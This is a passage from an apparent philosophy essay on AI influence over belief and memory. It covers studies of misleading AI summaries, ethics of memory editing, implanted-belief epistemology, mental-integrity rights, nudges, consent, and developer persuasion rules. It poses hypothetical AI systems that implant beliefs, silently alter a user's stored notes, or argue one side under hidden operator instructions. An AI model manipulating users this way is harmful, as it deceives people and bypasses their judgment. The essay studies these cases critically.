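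The researchers then had 331 people watch one of the clips and, a day or two later, read a summary of it. In some summaries, the researchers had swapped the stop sign for a yield sign, or the reverse. When asked to choose between the two signs, 83.6% of the people who read an accurate summary picked the right one, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading summary. Because the researchers had planted this error, the experiment doesn't show that the models' own mistakes, which were mostly omissions, would distort memory as much.

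It also doesn't show how many memories changed, an objection Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made to Loftus's experiments in 1985. A person who never noticed the sign, or who remembers it but trusts the later account more, will also give the misleading answer. Suppose a share of readers answer from the summary whatever it says, and everyone else answers from memory. That share is then the difference in accuracy between the two groups, 83.6 − 44.8 = 38.8%, and everyone else is right 44.8 ÷ 61.2, or 73%, of the time. Some of the 39% may have acquired a memory of the wrong sign, while others may have relied on the summary as testimony, which need not bypass their judgment.

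Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that errors were as common when people thought a human had written the summary as when they thought an AI had, and that people's trust in AI made no difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that the participants were all just relying on testimony, because people who defer to a source for a reason should defer less when they trust it less.

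AI help may also affect how people judge an event. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a video of a robbery and write a witness statement with help from GPT. Those who used GPT without special instructions judged the intruder more harshly than those who used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. This is only a hint, because the study was small and nobody wrote a statement without AI.

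A record of the original event helps reduce the effect of misinformation on memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Watching the body-camera footage largely reduced the effect, and so did looking for errors. The resident could do something similar by searching for the engineer's report, but she would first have to doubt her memory. "People don't usually question their own memory," Pataranutaporn says in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*.

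In all these experiments, participants read or saw the false detail and had a chance to reject it, and many did. A neurointervention, which changes a person's mental states by acting physically on the brain, could remove that chance.

### The ethics of editing one's own memory

Some people have good reason to want their memories changed. An assault survivor, for example, may panic for years in places that are safe. *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* explains that most therapies teach people a new, calmer response but leave the original memory intact, so the fear can return. Treatments using reconsolidation might weaken the traumatic memory itself and give more lasting relief.

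The US President's Council on Bioethics was uneasy about this in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). In one example, a man witnesses a murder and takes propranolol so that the memory won't haunt him. The Council feared that he would come to think of the murder as more tolerable than it was. It also worried that people might use such drugs to escape remorse for what they had done, and thought some people have a duty to remember terrible events on behalf of everyone else.

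Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg, in *The Normativity of Memory Modification* (2008), divide the worries about memory editing into separate questions about truth, obligation and self-knowledge. Editing a memory can leave someone with false beliefs about the past, but people don't need every truth about their lives, and some truths do them more harm than good. Obligations are harder to set aside, since a witness who erased the memory of a crime before the trial would wrong the victim. Editing can also reduce self-knowledge, and a person who forgets how a marriage failed may repeat the same mistakes. Liao and Sandberg conclude that people may decide for themselves whether to edit a memory if they have no duty to keep it and the change would not seriously harm them or anyone else.

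In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (2011), Alexandre Erler argues that editing memories can make a life inauthentic by making the person's picture of their life less truthful, or by stopping them from responding to past events as they have reason to. For example, a woman who erased her anger at a business partner who cheated her would lose a response that the facts justified.

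Erler's account allows for treating trauma, because an assault survivor's panic in a supermarket isn't a response to any danger there. A drug that reduced the panic and left the memory intact would make her reactions fit the facts better. This is roughly what propranolol did in the 2009 experiment, where people lost the fear but still expected the shock. Convincing a survivor that the assault never happened would be very different, because it would give her a false belief.

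The legal scholar Adam Kolber argued in 2006 that concerns like the Council's do not justify broad restrictions on drugs that dampen traumatic memories. This seems right for a patient who understands the treatment and chooses it. But the resident didn't choose her memory of the report. If she had, and remembered choosing it, she would know not to count it as evidence about the barrier.

### Whether an implanted belief can be knowledge

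J. Adam Carter argues in *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) that a belief has to be autonomous to count as knowledge. On his view, the resident doesn't know that the barrier will pay for itself, even if the implanted belief is true and the system that implanted it is nearly always right.

The argument starts from a case invented by Keith Lehrer. A surgeon puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Mr Truetemp doesn't know about the device, has no idea why he keeps thinking about the temperature, and never checks a thermometer. Most philosophers who study knowledge agree that he doesn't know the temperature, and the usual explanation is that his belief is unjustified.

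Carter alters the case so that this explanation no longer works. In one version, the device also gives Truetemp a good reason for each temperature belief and makes him base the belief on it. In another, it rearranges his mind so that the temperature beliefs fit with how he forms and evaluates his other beliefs. Carter says Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature, because the device, not Truetemp, is responsible for all of this. Knowledge must therefore require more than justification.

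A second case suggests what that might be. Ann and Beth both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth until everything in her mind about Roman history matched Ann's. Carter holds that Ann knows the scribe's name and Beth doesn't, although nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them.

Carter therefore defines autonomy partly by a belief's history. A belief isn't autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted their cognitive abilities and, for that reason, can't easily give it up. The second condition allows an implanted belief to become autonomous. If Truetemp learned about the device, found that it was reliable and kept his beliefs although he could have dropped them, they would become his own.

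Chris Tweedt objects to this second part in a review of *Autonomous knowledge*. A device could rebuild Truetemp's whole mind without his permission and still leave him able to drop a belief when he meets strong evidence against it. His beliefs would then be autonomous by Carter's definition, but Carter says they wouldn't be. Tweedt would keep only the part about history. But a resident might discover the implant, work through the figures and still believe that the barrier will pay for itself. On Tweedt's version, it is unclear how she could come to know this, unless her checking counts as acquiring the belief again.

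Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, doubts that Carter has found a new condition on knowledge. On Ernest Sosa's theory, a person knows something when their belief is accurate because of their own competence, as when an archer hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust. Truetemp's beliefs are accurate because of the device, so Sosa's theory already explains why Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. Sylvan also points out that animals seem to know things, such as where their food is, without governing their beliefs in any demanding sense, so autonomy is at most a condition on reflective knowledge.

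Sylvan also objects that if Beth's mind really matches Ann's, then she now holds the belief in a way that exercises her reason, just as Ann does, and there is no basis for denying that she knows it. If her belief is just a symptom of brainwashing, the two women aren't alike. Sylvan compares Beth to a North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism. The trust has a bad origin, but the viewer can still come to know from the forecast that it will rain tomorrow. Graham (2024), in *The self saves the day!*, is also unconvinced by Carter's condition, but accepts it for the sake of argument to discuss why knowledge is valuable.

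The comparison with the North Korean viewer leaves out that the viewer, unlike Beth, knows where the belief came from. The viewer knows that the forecast came from state television, and could stop believing such forecasts after a few turned out wrong. If Beth's mind matches Ann's, she presumably seems to remember reading about Tiro in a book. She would give up her belief if the book turned out to be unreliable, even though the book had nothing to do with why she holds it. She would keep the belief if the scientists turned out to be liars.

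John Tillson argues in *Might Knowledge Be Insertable?* that it might be possible to insert knowledge into a person. One obstacle is Daniel Dennett's case of a surgeon who gives a man called Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is rational, he will drop the belief as soon as someone asks for the brother's name, because he also believes that he is an only child. Tillson concludes that insertion may still be possible, but that an inserted belief would have to fit with the person's other beliefs.

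Another obstacle is that a surgeon might be able to insert a belief but not a justification for it. Tillson replies that the surgeon could insert the belief along with the information that it came from a source the person already trusts. The person would then have much the same grounds for believing it as someone who had heard it from that source.

Tillson also considers Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning happens to create in a swamp. Davidson holds that the copy can't recognise anyone or mean anything by its words, because it has no history with people or things. Tillson finds this pedantic, since the copy would act and feel just as the original did, and says that it "as good as knows". Even if Tillson is right about Swampman, a belief's history is useful in practice, because Tillson's label of origin, if true, would let the resident reconsider the belief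 if its source turned out to be bad.

### What a known source is worth

Suppose the resident is 50% sure that the barrier will pay for itself when she reads a genuine engineer's report concluding that it will. She thinks such a report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so she is now 90% sure.

A month later, she learns that the engineer would have written the same report whatever the figures showed. This makes the report worthless as evidence, so she can divide her odds by nine and return to 50%.

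If an AI system had implanted the belief at the same strength, she would also be 90% sure. But if she then read that the system was unreliable, she wouldn't revise the belief, because she wouldn't connect it with the system. A false memory of the engineer's report would be worse, since it would lead her to investigate the wrong source.

The mistake also affects her later conclusions. Suppose she hears about a maintenance contract that is twice as likely to exist if the barrier will lose money. If she has returned to 50%, her odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%, but if she still has the implanted 90%, they fall only to 9 to 2, or 82%.

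A general warning would not help her much. Suppose she has 100 beliefs about the town, holds each with 90% confidence, and learns that a system implanted ten of them without regard to the truth. If she knows which ten, she can lower those to 50% and leave the other 90 alone. If she doesn't, the best she can do is to treat every belief as having a 10% chance of being an implant:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

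She becomes slightly less sure of 90 beliefs that deserved her confidence, and remains far too sure of the ten that didn't.

Carter discusses a case in which an FBI official tells a man that one of his beliefs comes from an implanted memory. The man now has a good reason to give up that belief, but only because somebody kept a record of the implant and chose to tell him.

### Forgotten sources

People forget where most of their ordinary beliefs came from. Few could say who told them that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or how they know that a cousin is allergic to nuts. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that this is reasonable, because keeping track of the grounds for every belief would clutter people's limited memories. If an implanted belief is defective because it has no known source, most ordinary beliefs seem to be defective too.

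People who remember the source of a belief also do not always retract the belief when that source is discredited. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the scores. Students who had been told they did well still rated themselves as better at the task than those who had been told they did badly. The resident can and should therefore return from 90% to 50%, but she may not get all the way back.

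One reply is that a person has usually judged an ordinary belief plausible before forgetting where it came from. Suppose a system tells the resident 100 things, half of them false, and she rejects 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. She keeps 45 true beliefs and 20 false ones, so 69% of them are true even after she has forgotten the source. If the system had implanted all 100, only half would be true. But this advantage depends on her ability to tell true claims from false ones, and listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell them apart.

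People can recheck most ordinary beliefs without knowing where they came from. Anyone who doubts that Canberra is Australia's capital can look at an atlas, and anyone unsure whether a cousin can eat nuts can ask the cousin. People can recheck some implanted beliefs too, but a false memory of the evidence gives them less reason to do so.

A forgotten source may also be recoverable. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that articles from distrusted sources persuaded people less than the same articles from trusted ones, but that the difference had disappeared four weeks later. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of an argument's source brought the difference back. People could still discount what a distrusted source had told them once they were reminded which source it was.

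The objection is right that forgetting can put a belief from an honest answer in the same position as an implanted one. If the resident has forgotten that her belief came from the AI-drafted letter to the council, she can't withdraw it when she learns that the system is unreliable. But unless she has deleted the conversation, she can search it for "barrier" and find the draft.

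## Whether the route matters or only the effect

Someone could get the resident to believe that it will rain by telling her the forecast, by pointing at dark clouds, or by stimulating the right circuits in her brain. In each case she ends up with the same belief, and it may be true. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, uses this kind of example to distinguish influencing a mind from interfering with it.

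Suppose, as Tillson imagines, that an AI system implanted a belief in a user with an accurate label of its origin, so that she could trace and reconsider it. If the implant would still wrong her, the route matters in itself. If not, the norm against implanting beliefs is about effects, and a careful enough system could in principle be allowed to edit people's beliefs.

### Going around the senses

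The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel thought it strange that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would protect people from severe interference with their minds. Douglas and Forsberg's *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021) lists some of Bublitz and Merkel's examples: a restaurant spikes drinks with a substance that increases appetite, an online shop uses subliminal images, and someone secretly alters another person's brain activity through an implanted electrode. European law already guarantees respect for "mental integrity", but according to *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, the treaties don't define it.

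Bublitz and Merkel base their argument on control. People can think about what they see and hear, doubt it and decide what to make of it, but they have no such opportunity with a drug in their drink.

In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz turns this into a rule that courts could apply. An intervention is indirect if it consists of stimuli that people perceive through their external senses, and direct if it reaches the brain some other way. Bublitz argues that the law should prohibit direct interventions made without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech.

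This rule doesn't assume that the mind is separate from the brain. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, agree with Bublitz that talk therapy, drugs and brain stimulation all begin with a physical process in the brain. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* suggests that directness matters because an electrode can change a mental state without conscious, rational processing, not because it touches the nervous system. If so, directness is only an unreliable sign that an influence bypasses this processing, since a subliminal image also bypasses it despite entering through the eyes.

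The rule would also do little to restrain today's chatbots. They affect people only through words, sounds and pictures, so all their influence is indirect, including lying. But Bublitz doesn't consider all indirect influence acceptable. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Bublitz gives several criteria for undue influence, including how much control and awareness people have, whether the influence bypasses rational thinking or exploits weaknesses, and what its aims are.

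### The parity principle

Neil Levy denies that the route matters in itself. He defends a parity principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. In the strong version, the mind extends into the tools people think with, so altering those tools is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering the brain. In the weak version, which does not assume that the mind extends into tools, altering a person's surroundings is ethically on a par with altering the brain to the extent that our reasons for objecting to the second also apply to the first.

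The strong version relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis. Danaher retells their best-known example in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*. Inga remembers where she needs to go, while Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that both are remembering. If so, someone who changes an address in Otto's notebook has altered his memory. An AI assistant that stores a user's notes could alter the user's memory in the same way. If the resident relies on it to remember what an engineer told her, and it silently changes "upkeep $0.8m a year" to "upkeep negligible", it comes close to implanting a memory without touching her brain.

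In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, DeMarco and Ford (2014) reject the strong version of the principle and substantially modify the weak one. They accept that minds depend on external props but argue that parity shouldn't rest on the extended mind. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* also denies that theories like the extended mind support parity.

This criticism seems right, because whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind doesn't settle how badly someone wrongs him by altering it. Douglas makes a similar point about tearing a page out of someone's diary. He is willing to say that this could violate a right against mental interference. But he adds that anyone who finds this implausible can limit the right to the part of the mind inside the head, since the mind and its moral protection need not have the same boundaries.

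The weak version is harder to reject because it mostly requires consistency. Anyone who objects to an implanted belief because the person can't trace where it came from must also object, though less strongly, to the unsupported claim in the drafted letter.

Levy uses the principle against Bublitz and Merkel, who argue that direct interventions produce mental states that people control less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy replies that interventions a person processes psychologically can be just as destructive in both respects, while some direct interventions may be harmless. He adds that for the foreseeable future, indirect interventions threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply, so directness isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

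The experiments with biased writing assistants support that last point, since ordinary text on a screen was enough to shift people's opinions. But Bublitz's rule could still be a good law. A ban on altering someone's brain without consent would prevent few legitimate acts, whereas a similar ban on indirect influence would cover most human conversation.

Danaher accepts that the route can make a moral difference, but thinks that changing the brain directly may be better than using an external device. He compares a phone app that tells people what they ought to do with a drug or implant that makes them better at judging for themselves, and argues that the app is more likely to replace their conscious moral reasoning. His argument concerns technology meant to improve moral behaviour, and he presents it as a bet on current trends. If he is right, ranking influences by how physically invasive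 they are would be a mistake.

### A right against mental interference

Douglas's 2024 argument starts with an intervention that has a good effect. Your housemate Lucien is gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. He feels much better for a week, with no side effects. You seem to have wronged him, but it is hard to say how.

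That Lucien had no chance to refuse doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with using the electrodes, because people change each other's minds without permission all the time, for instance by complimenting a stranger's outfit. Douglas changes the case to rule out three other explanations. He supposes that a brain tumour was causing the gloom, so Lucien had no control over his mood to lose. He imagines that a barista had been spiking Lucien's coffee with a gloom-inducing drug, so the mood was never independent of other people. To rule out interference with Lucien's reasoning, he confines the gloom to wordless dreams that Lucien never remembers. Using the electrodes still seems at least mildly wrong.

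The wrong isn't only to his body, because it would seem less serious if the current changed his neurons to the same extent but had no mental effect. Douglas concludes that the best explanation is a right against mental interference.

The tumour case is also a problem for accounts based on control. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes a definition of mental integrity as a person's "mastery of his mental states". Lucien had no mastery over his gloom, yet you wronged him by removing it.

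The argument depends on intuitions, and some people may not mind if a housemate improves a dream they will never remember. It is also weaker evidence about the route than it seems, because Lucien gets the electrodes in all these versions. In another of Douglas's cases, you instead play a buzzing sound like that of a lamp that was on when Lucien received some good news. He unconsciously associates the sound with how he felt then and has a happier dream. Douglas finds it plausible that this is mental interference too, although it works through Lucien's ears. That supports Levy's view that the skull is the wrong boundary. But it doesn't show that only effects matter, since you could also cheer Lucien up by telling him some good news, and that wouldn't wrong him.

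Douglas (2024) relied on a deliberately narrow condition, that changing someone's mental states by purely physical means counts as interference. He hesitated to extend it to everything that bypasses reasoning, because wearing perfume on a date would then count as interference.

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the book that followed, Douglas uses a broader criterion. He argues that the right against mental interference covers some changes made by processes that are insensitive to reasons, meaning that their results would be the same even if the relevant reasons were different. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the change must be significant. Neurointerventions without consent are the clearest violations, but Douglas argues that psychological influences can also violate the right, such as subliminal images and the conditioning in computer game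 loot boxes, which players open for random rewards. His second argument for the right is that if people own themselves, they own their minds, and ownership implies a right against interference.

In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about one page of the book, Douglas says that interfering with a mental state is worse if the state is important. A state could be important because many others depend on it, like the belief that scientific method is reliable, or because the person treasures it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. By this standard, interfering with the resident's general trust in AI systems would be worse than interfering with her view of one barrier. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects also make interference worse, such as a passion for model trains that you develop after a drug in your coffee lifts your mood.

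The criterion also raises the question of whether the person must respond to reasons or whether it is enough that the overall process does. Suppose an AI system studies the barrier's costs and implants whichever belief the figures support. With different figures it would have implanted the opposite belief, so the process responds to reasons even though the resident doesn't. The norm has to rule this out, because it defines bypassing by the person's own assessment of reasons. Douglas's treatment of neurointerventions supports the same conclusion, since good judgment by the person intervening doesn't seem to make an intervention without consent acceptable.

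### A right to form attitudes for reasons

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* defines that right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and argues that influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only when it seeks to engage their rational faculties. This rules out secret drugs and subliminal messages, as well as advertising and nudges that give no reasons.

The right to form attitudes for reasons has the same implications as Douglas's right in most dramatic cases, but the two differ over small ones. Douglas's right has a threshold, so a jingle that makes someone like a brand of soap slightly more might not violate it. The other has no obvious threshold, so the jingle isn't fully permissible. That seems too strict for ordinary life, where people cheer each other up with music and make arguments more pleasant with a good dinner. The word "fully" may help, since something can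 be less than fully permissible and still be acceptable.

The two rights also apply differently to Lucien's dreams. Someone who feels gloomy under an imaginary sky isn't obviously forming an attitude for reasons, so a right to form attitudes for reasons may not explain why using the electrodes wrongs him. This matters less for a norm about beliefs, because people do form beliefs for reasons, and a right to do that is close to the minimal version of the norm.

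### Whether nudges give reasons

A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, without removing any option or attaching a penalty to it. Placing salads at eye level is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Critics say nudges bypass reasoning. Many defenders agree, but say that something will influence people's choices anyway, so it might as well be something helpful.

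Levy rejects the premise they share. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to such reasons. People take a default or prominent option as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often rational. His earlier *Nudges in a post-truth world* counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if the process is fast or unconscious.

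One of Levy's examples comes from medicine. When researchers described a patient to lung specialists, 54% said they would order a CT scan. When they told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, arguing that only clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence.

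A rough calculation supports him. If the two percentages were one doctor's confidence that the scan is warranted, before and after hearing about the order, the odds would rise from 54:46 to 71:29, a factor of about 2.1. That would be reasonable if a colleague is about twice as likely to order a scan for a patient who needs one as for one who doesn't, and most doctors presumably do better than that. The percentages are shares of a group, not one doctor's confidence, so the calculation shows only that the effect isn't too large to be rational.

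Levy's account works less well when nobody has recommended anything. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot get extra votes even where officials draw the order by lot. Levy says a reasoning process misfires here, much as good reasoning goes wrong when someone supplies a false premise. He also accepts that a badly chosen default can undermine autonomy, as a lie does, by giving people a bad reason.

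In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas asks whether people recognise a recommendation or merely imagine one. Someone who took every dropped receipt as advice to visit the shop that printed it wouldn't be recognising advice, even if a shopkeeper had once dropped a receipt for that purpose, because any receipt would have had the same effect.

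In most studies that have tested this, telling people that a nudge is a recommendation doesn't make it more effective, though it should if they were responding to a real recommendation. In an experiment at railway stations, moving healthy food to a better position worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed why, and only 3 of 91 customers correctly identified the nudge. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* also reports that openly explained nudges work as well as unexplained ones.

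This evidence isn't decisive. If people already assume that the shop recommends whatever it displays prominently, they learn nothing new from an explanation. In another experiment that Douglas cites, when one option was the default, people were more likely to say they had chosen what the experimenters wanted. A better test would be to tell people that a coin toss had picked the default. If they treat defaults as recommendations, the default's effect should then mostly disappear.

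Levy could instead say that a nudge gives people a reason whenever their response to it tracks the reasons they have. Douglas tests this with a prison cafeteria whose staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air because prisoners drink too little water. The prisoners know about the spray but can't avoid it. If the hormone works better on prisoners who are more dehydrated, their response tracks their reasons to drink. On this view, the spray therefore gives them reasons, but it doesn't seem to treat them as rational agents.

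This is awkward for most people who defend nudges, since few of them want to defend the spray too. It is less of a problem for Levy, because the parity principle already commits him to judging the spray by its effects. For everyone else, the case suggests that tracking reasons isn't enough. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) also worries that people can reason well under a nudge and still end up serving the designer's aims.

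### Five cases

The four criteria lead to different verdicts when a system tries to influence what the resident believes about the barrier. The table applies each criterion as stated to five cases. In the first, the resident asks a clinic to implant a memory of a genuine report that she once read but has forgotten. In the second, the planning website flashes "the barrier pays" too briefly for her to notice. The third is a real photograph of a family in their flooded kitchen. The fourth is a spreadsheet that includes upkeep and has a discount rate already filled in. The fifth is an accurate report that omits the evidence on one side.

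| Case | Bublitz: did it go around the senses without consent? | Levy: what did it do to her? | Douglas: was it a significant change, insensitive to reasons? | *The Right to Mental Autonomy*: did it engage her reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True memory implanted by consent | Permitted, because she consented | Permitted if it leaves her thinking no worse | Permitted, because she waived the right | Permitted if consent waives the right |
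| Subliminal image | Unclear | Wrong if it distorts her judgment | Wrong if the change is significant | Wrong |
| Photograph of suffering | Permitted | Permitted if it helps her see what floods do | Permitted if her response tracks the harm | Permitted if it gives her a reason |
| Default discount rate | Permitted | Depends on whether the rate is a good one | Depends on how she responds to it | Depends on whether it gives her a reason |
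| One-sided report | Permitted | Wrong if it misleads her | Permitted | Probably permitted |

It is unclear how Bublitz's rule applies to the subliminal image, because the image passes through the eyes without the person consciously perceiving it. Bublitz and Merkel include such images among their examples of interference, so they evidently care about conscious control as well as the path into the brain. The size of the effect can also matter. If the image raised the resident's confidence from 50% to 51%, it might be excusable under Douglas's threshold, but it would still violate the right to form attitudes for reasons.

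The photograph can affect the resident's judgment in two ways. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* discusses an example from Douglas in which someone who feels too little for the global poor arranges to see images of them on television, to change a feeling that doesn't match the facts. Similarly, the picture of the flooded kitchen may help the resident understand how bad a flood is, which bears on whether to build the barrier. But a flooded kitchen looks the same whether the river floods every five years or once a century. If the picture also raises her estimate of how often floods happen, that change is insensitive to the relevant reasons.

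The default discount rate matters more than it seems to. With upkeep included, the barrier gains the town $3.1m at a rate of 3% but loses it $2.0m at 4%, so whoever fills in the rate decides whether the calculation shows a gain or a loss. If the resident takes the rate as advice from the town's accountants, she is relying on testimony, as Levy would say. If she never notices it, she isn't responding to anything. But she can see and change the rate, unlike the subliminal image.

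The one-sided report shows the limits of judging influence by its route, because the objection to it is about honesty. She reads it, reasons about it and changes her mind because of what it says, so it largely meets the three process criteria. It fails Levy's criterion if she ends up with a false belief. That criterion gives less reason to object to Breakey's rational manipulation, which leads her to a true belief.

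### Asking for direct change

Every criterion can permit the implanted memory if the resident's consent is valid. The norm that AI systems should *never* bypass people's scrutiny, taken literally, still forbids it. A person can waive a right, but this norm is a flat prohibition on the system, so the resident's consent doesn't lift it.

Suppose a flood once trapped the resident in her house, and she now panics whenever it rains hard. She asks an AI system that controls a medical brain stimulator to remove the fear. Douglas models the right over the mind on the right over the body, where consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be assault. Bublitz would prohibit only nonconsensual neurointerventions by default, and has few worries about voluntary treatment with psychedelic drugs. But Bublitz also wants strict regulation of consumer devices, and perhaps a moratorium on non-medical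 brain implants, so consent may not be enough outside medicine.

This case should be an exception to the norm. The resident can examine the proposed treatment and reject it, even though she can't examine the change as it happens. If she already knows that most rain is harmless, the treatment doesn't override her judgment.

It would be different if she were tired of worrying about the town's finances and asked the system to make her believe that the barrier will pay for itself. Her consent might mean that the system doesn't wrong her, but it wouldn't make the belief more likely to be true. She might also forget she had asked for it and assure the council that the barrier is a good investment. The councillors, who never consented to this, would then be relying on a belief that nobody had formed from evidence.

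Consent is hardest to interpret when the change affects the judgment a person uses to give it. Suppose a user asks the system to make her less suspicious of AI, and says afterwards that she is delighted. If the procedure leaves 95% of people delighted whether or not their suspicion was justified, her delight is no evidence that the change was a good idea. Her later approval can't make up for inadequate consent.

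Douglas accepts that people can consent in advance. A patient who is thinking clearly may agree to let a doctor hold them down and inject a calming drug if they become delirious. The doctor may then ignore their protests, because they can't decide competently while delirious. But the resident would still be competent after the first session of a treatment that reduced suspicion, so the system couldn't use that reason to continue if she wanted to stop. If she asked for more sessions than she had agreed to, the treatment might have caused the request. A cautious rule would let her stop at any time but require her to set the maximum number of sessions before the first one.

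She should also be told what else might change. Suspicion of AI affects how carefully she reads, which sources she opens and whose advice she takes, so she should hear about these effects even if philosophers can't agree on how much they count morally. The system should tell her whether it can reverse the change and how often people who had the treatment went on to miss errors they would previously have caught. That error rate would be more informative than how satisfied they were.

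How the system asks for consent also matters. According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, the debate has moved towards three conditions for acceptable nudging: the influence is easy to resist, it is transparent, and it meets a standard of rationality. A system that had flattered the resident for weeks before suggesting the treatment would probably fail the transparency condition. *Enslaving Minds* discusses the concern that influence may be impermissible when it exploits a person's need or weakness. Someone who panics in the rain may agree to almost anything that promises relief, so the system that offers the treatment shouldn't be her only source of advice about it.

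Before the first session, she could write down why she distrusts AI systems, which of those reasons she thinks are good, and what would convince her that the treatment had gone too far. She could give the page to a friend who isn't having the treatment. A month later, the friend could give her an AI-written report with a known error and see whether she still checks.

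## Putting the norm into practice

People can already ask an AI system to change their minds through conversation. For example, a man whose doctor has prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and the risk of a heart attack, might leave the packet unopened for a month and then ask an assistant to talk him into taking it. He wants to be influenced, so the norm has to specify what kind of influence the assistant may use.

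### One request under three versions

Under any version, the assistant should first ask why he hasn't started the statin. If he is already convinced but keeps forgetting, he needs an alarm at breakfast. Every version allows this, because an alarm changes his behavior without changing his beliefs. If he takes another medicine that could react with the statin, the assistant should send him to a pharmacist instead of trying to persuade him. But he may doubt that the drug is worth taking.

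He would have to weigh figures like these invented ones: of 100 men like him, 12 will have a heart attack in the next ten years without the drug and 9 will with it, while 2 will get muscle pain because of it. An advocate could truthfully tell him that the drug cuts his risk of a heart attack by a quarter, and a sceptic that for 97 men in 100 it doesn't change whether they have one.

| | Strict version | Default version | Minimal version |
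|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant produces | A one-page sheet with the counts out of 100, the side effects, a source for each figure and a note of what it leaves out | The same sheet | Nothing lasting, unless he asks for it |
| The assistant says | Where to find things on the sheet | The case for the drug, adding any new fact that matters to the sheet | The case for the drug, in conversation |
| The assistant declines | To argue, or even to say that his doctor is probably right | To rest the case on a figure that isn't on the sheet | Only what all three versions rule out |

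All three forbid the assistant to invent a statistic, hide the muscle pain, act hurt if he refuses, or slip remarks about heart attacks into later chats about his garden. The minimal version allows some appeals to feeling. If he has said he wants to see his granddaughter grow up, the assistant may mention her, because she is a real reason to avoid a heart attack.

He asked for the case in favour, so he can expect to hear mostly one side. The assistant should still mention muscle pain. If he learns about it only when his legs start to ache, he may stop taking the drug and stop believing the assistant.

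He might also say, "Tell me whatever works, even if it isn't true." The assistant should decline, because a lie would work only if he forgot he had asked for it. If he hears an honest case and still says no, the assistant should accept his decision and suggest he tell his doctor.

The strict version gives him the least of what he wanted. He asked for a conversation and got a second thing to leave unopened.

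### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is close to the minimal version on requests like his. In one example, a user writes that taxes are bad and adds, "Change my mind." The model is supposed to make the case for taxes. Replying that the user is entitled to an opinion and the model isn't there to convince anyone is marked as a violation, though the strict version would require roughly that reply.

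The rules are much tighter when nobody has asked for persuasion. The model must never steer users to serve its own agenda, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. This rules out the spreadsheet with the missing study, which a rule against bypassing alone might allow. The rule against lying also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. On questions with several reasonable answers, the model should by default present the strongest arguments for each, giving each answer space in proportion to its evidence and how widely people accept it.

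However, companies that build products on these models can override some of this. In another example, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action gets an argument against it, and may never learn about the instruction. OpenAI says that its usage policies still forbid some kinds of deception. It also says that in ChatGPT, other companies' settings must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. People using another company's app, such as a patient using a health app, have less protection.

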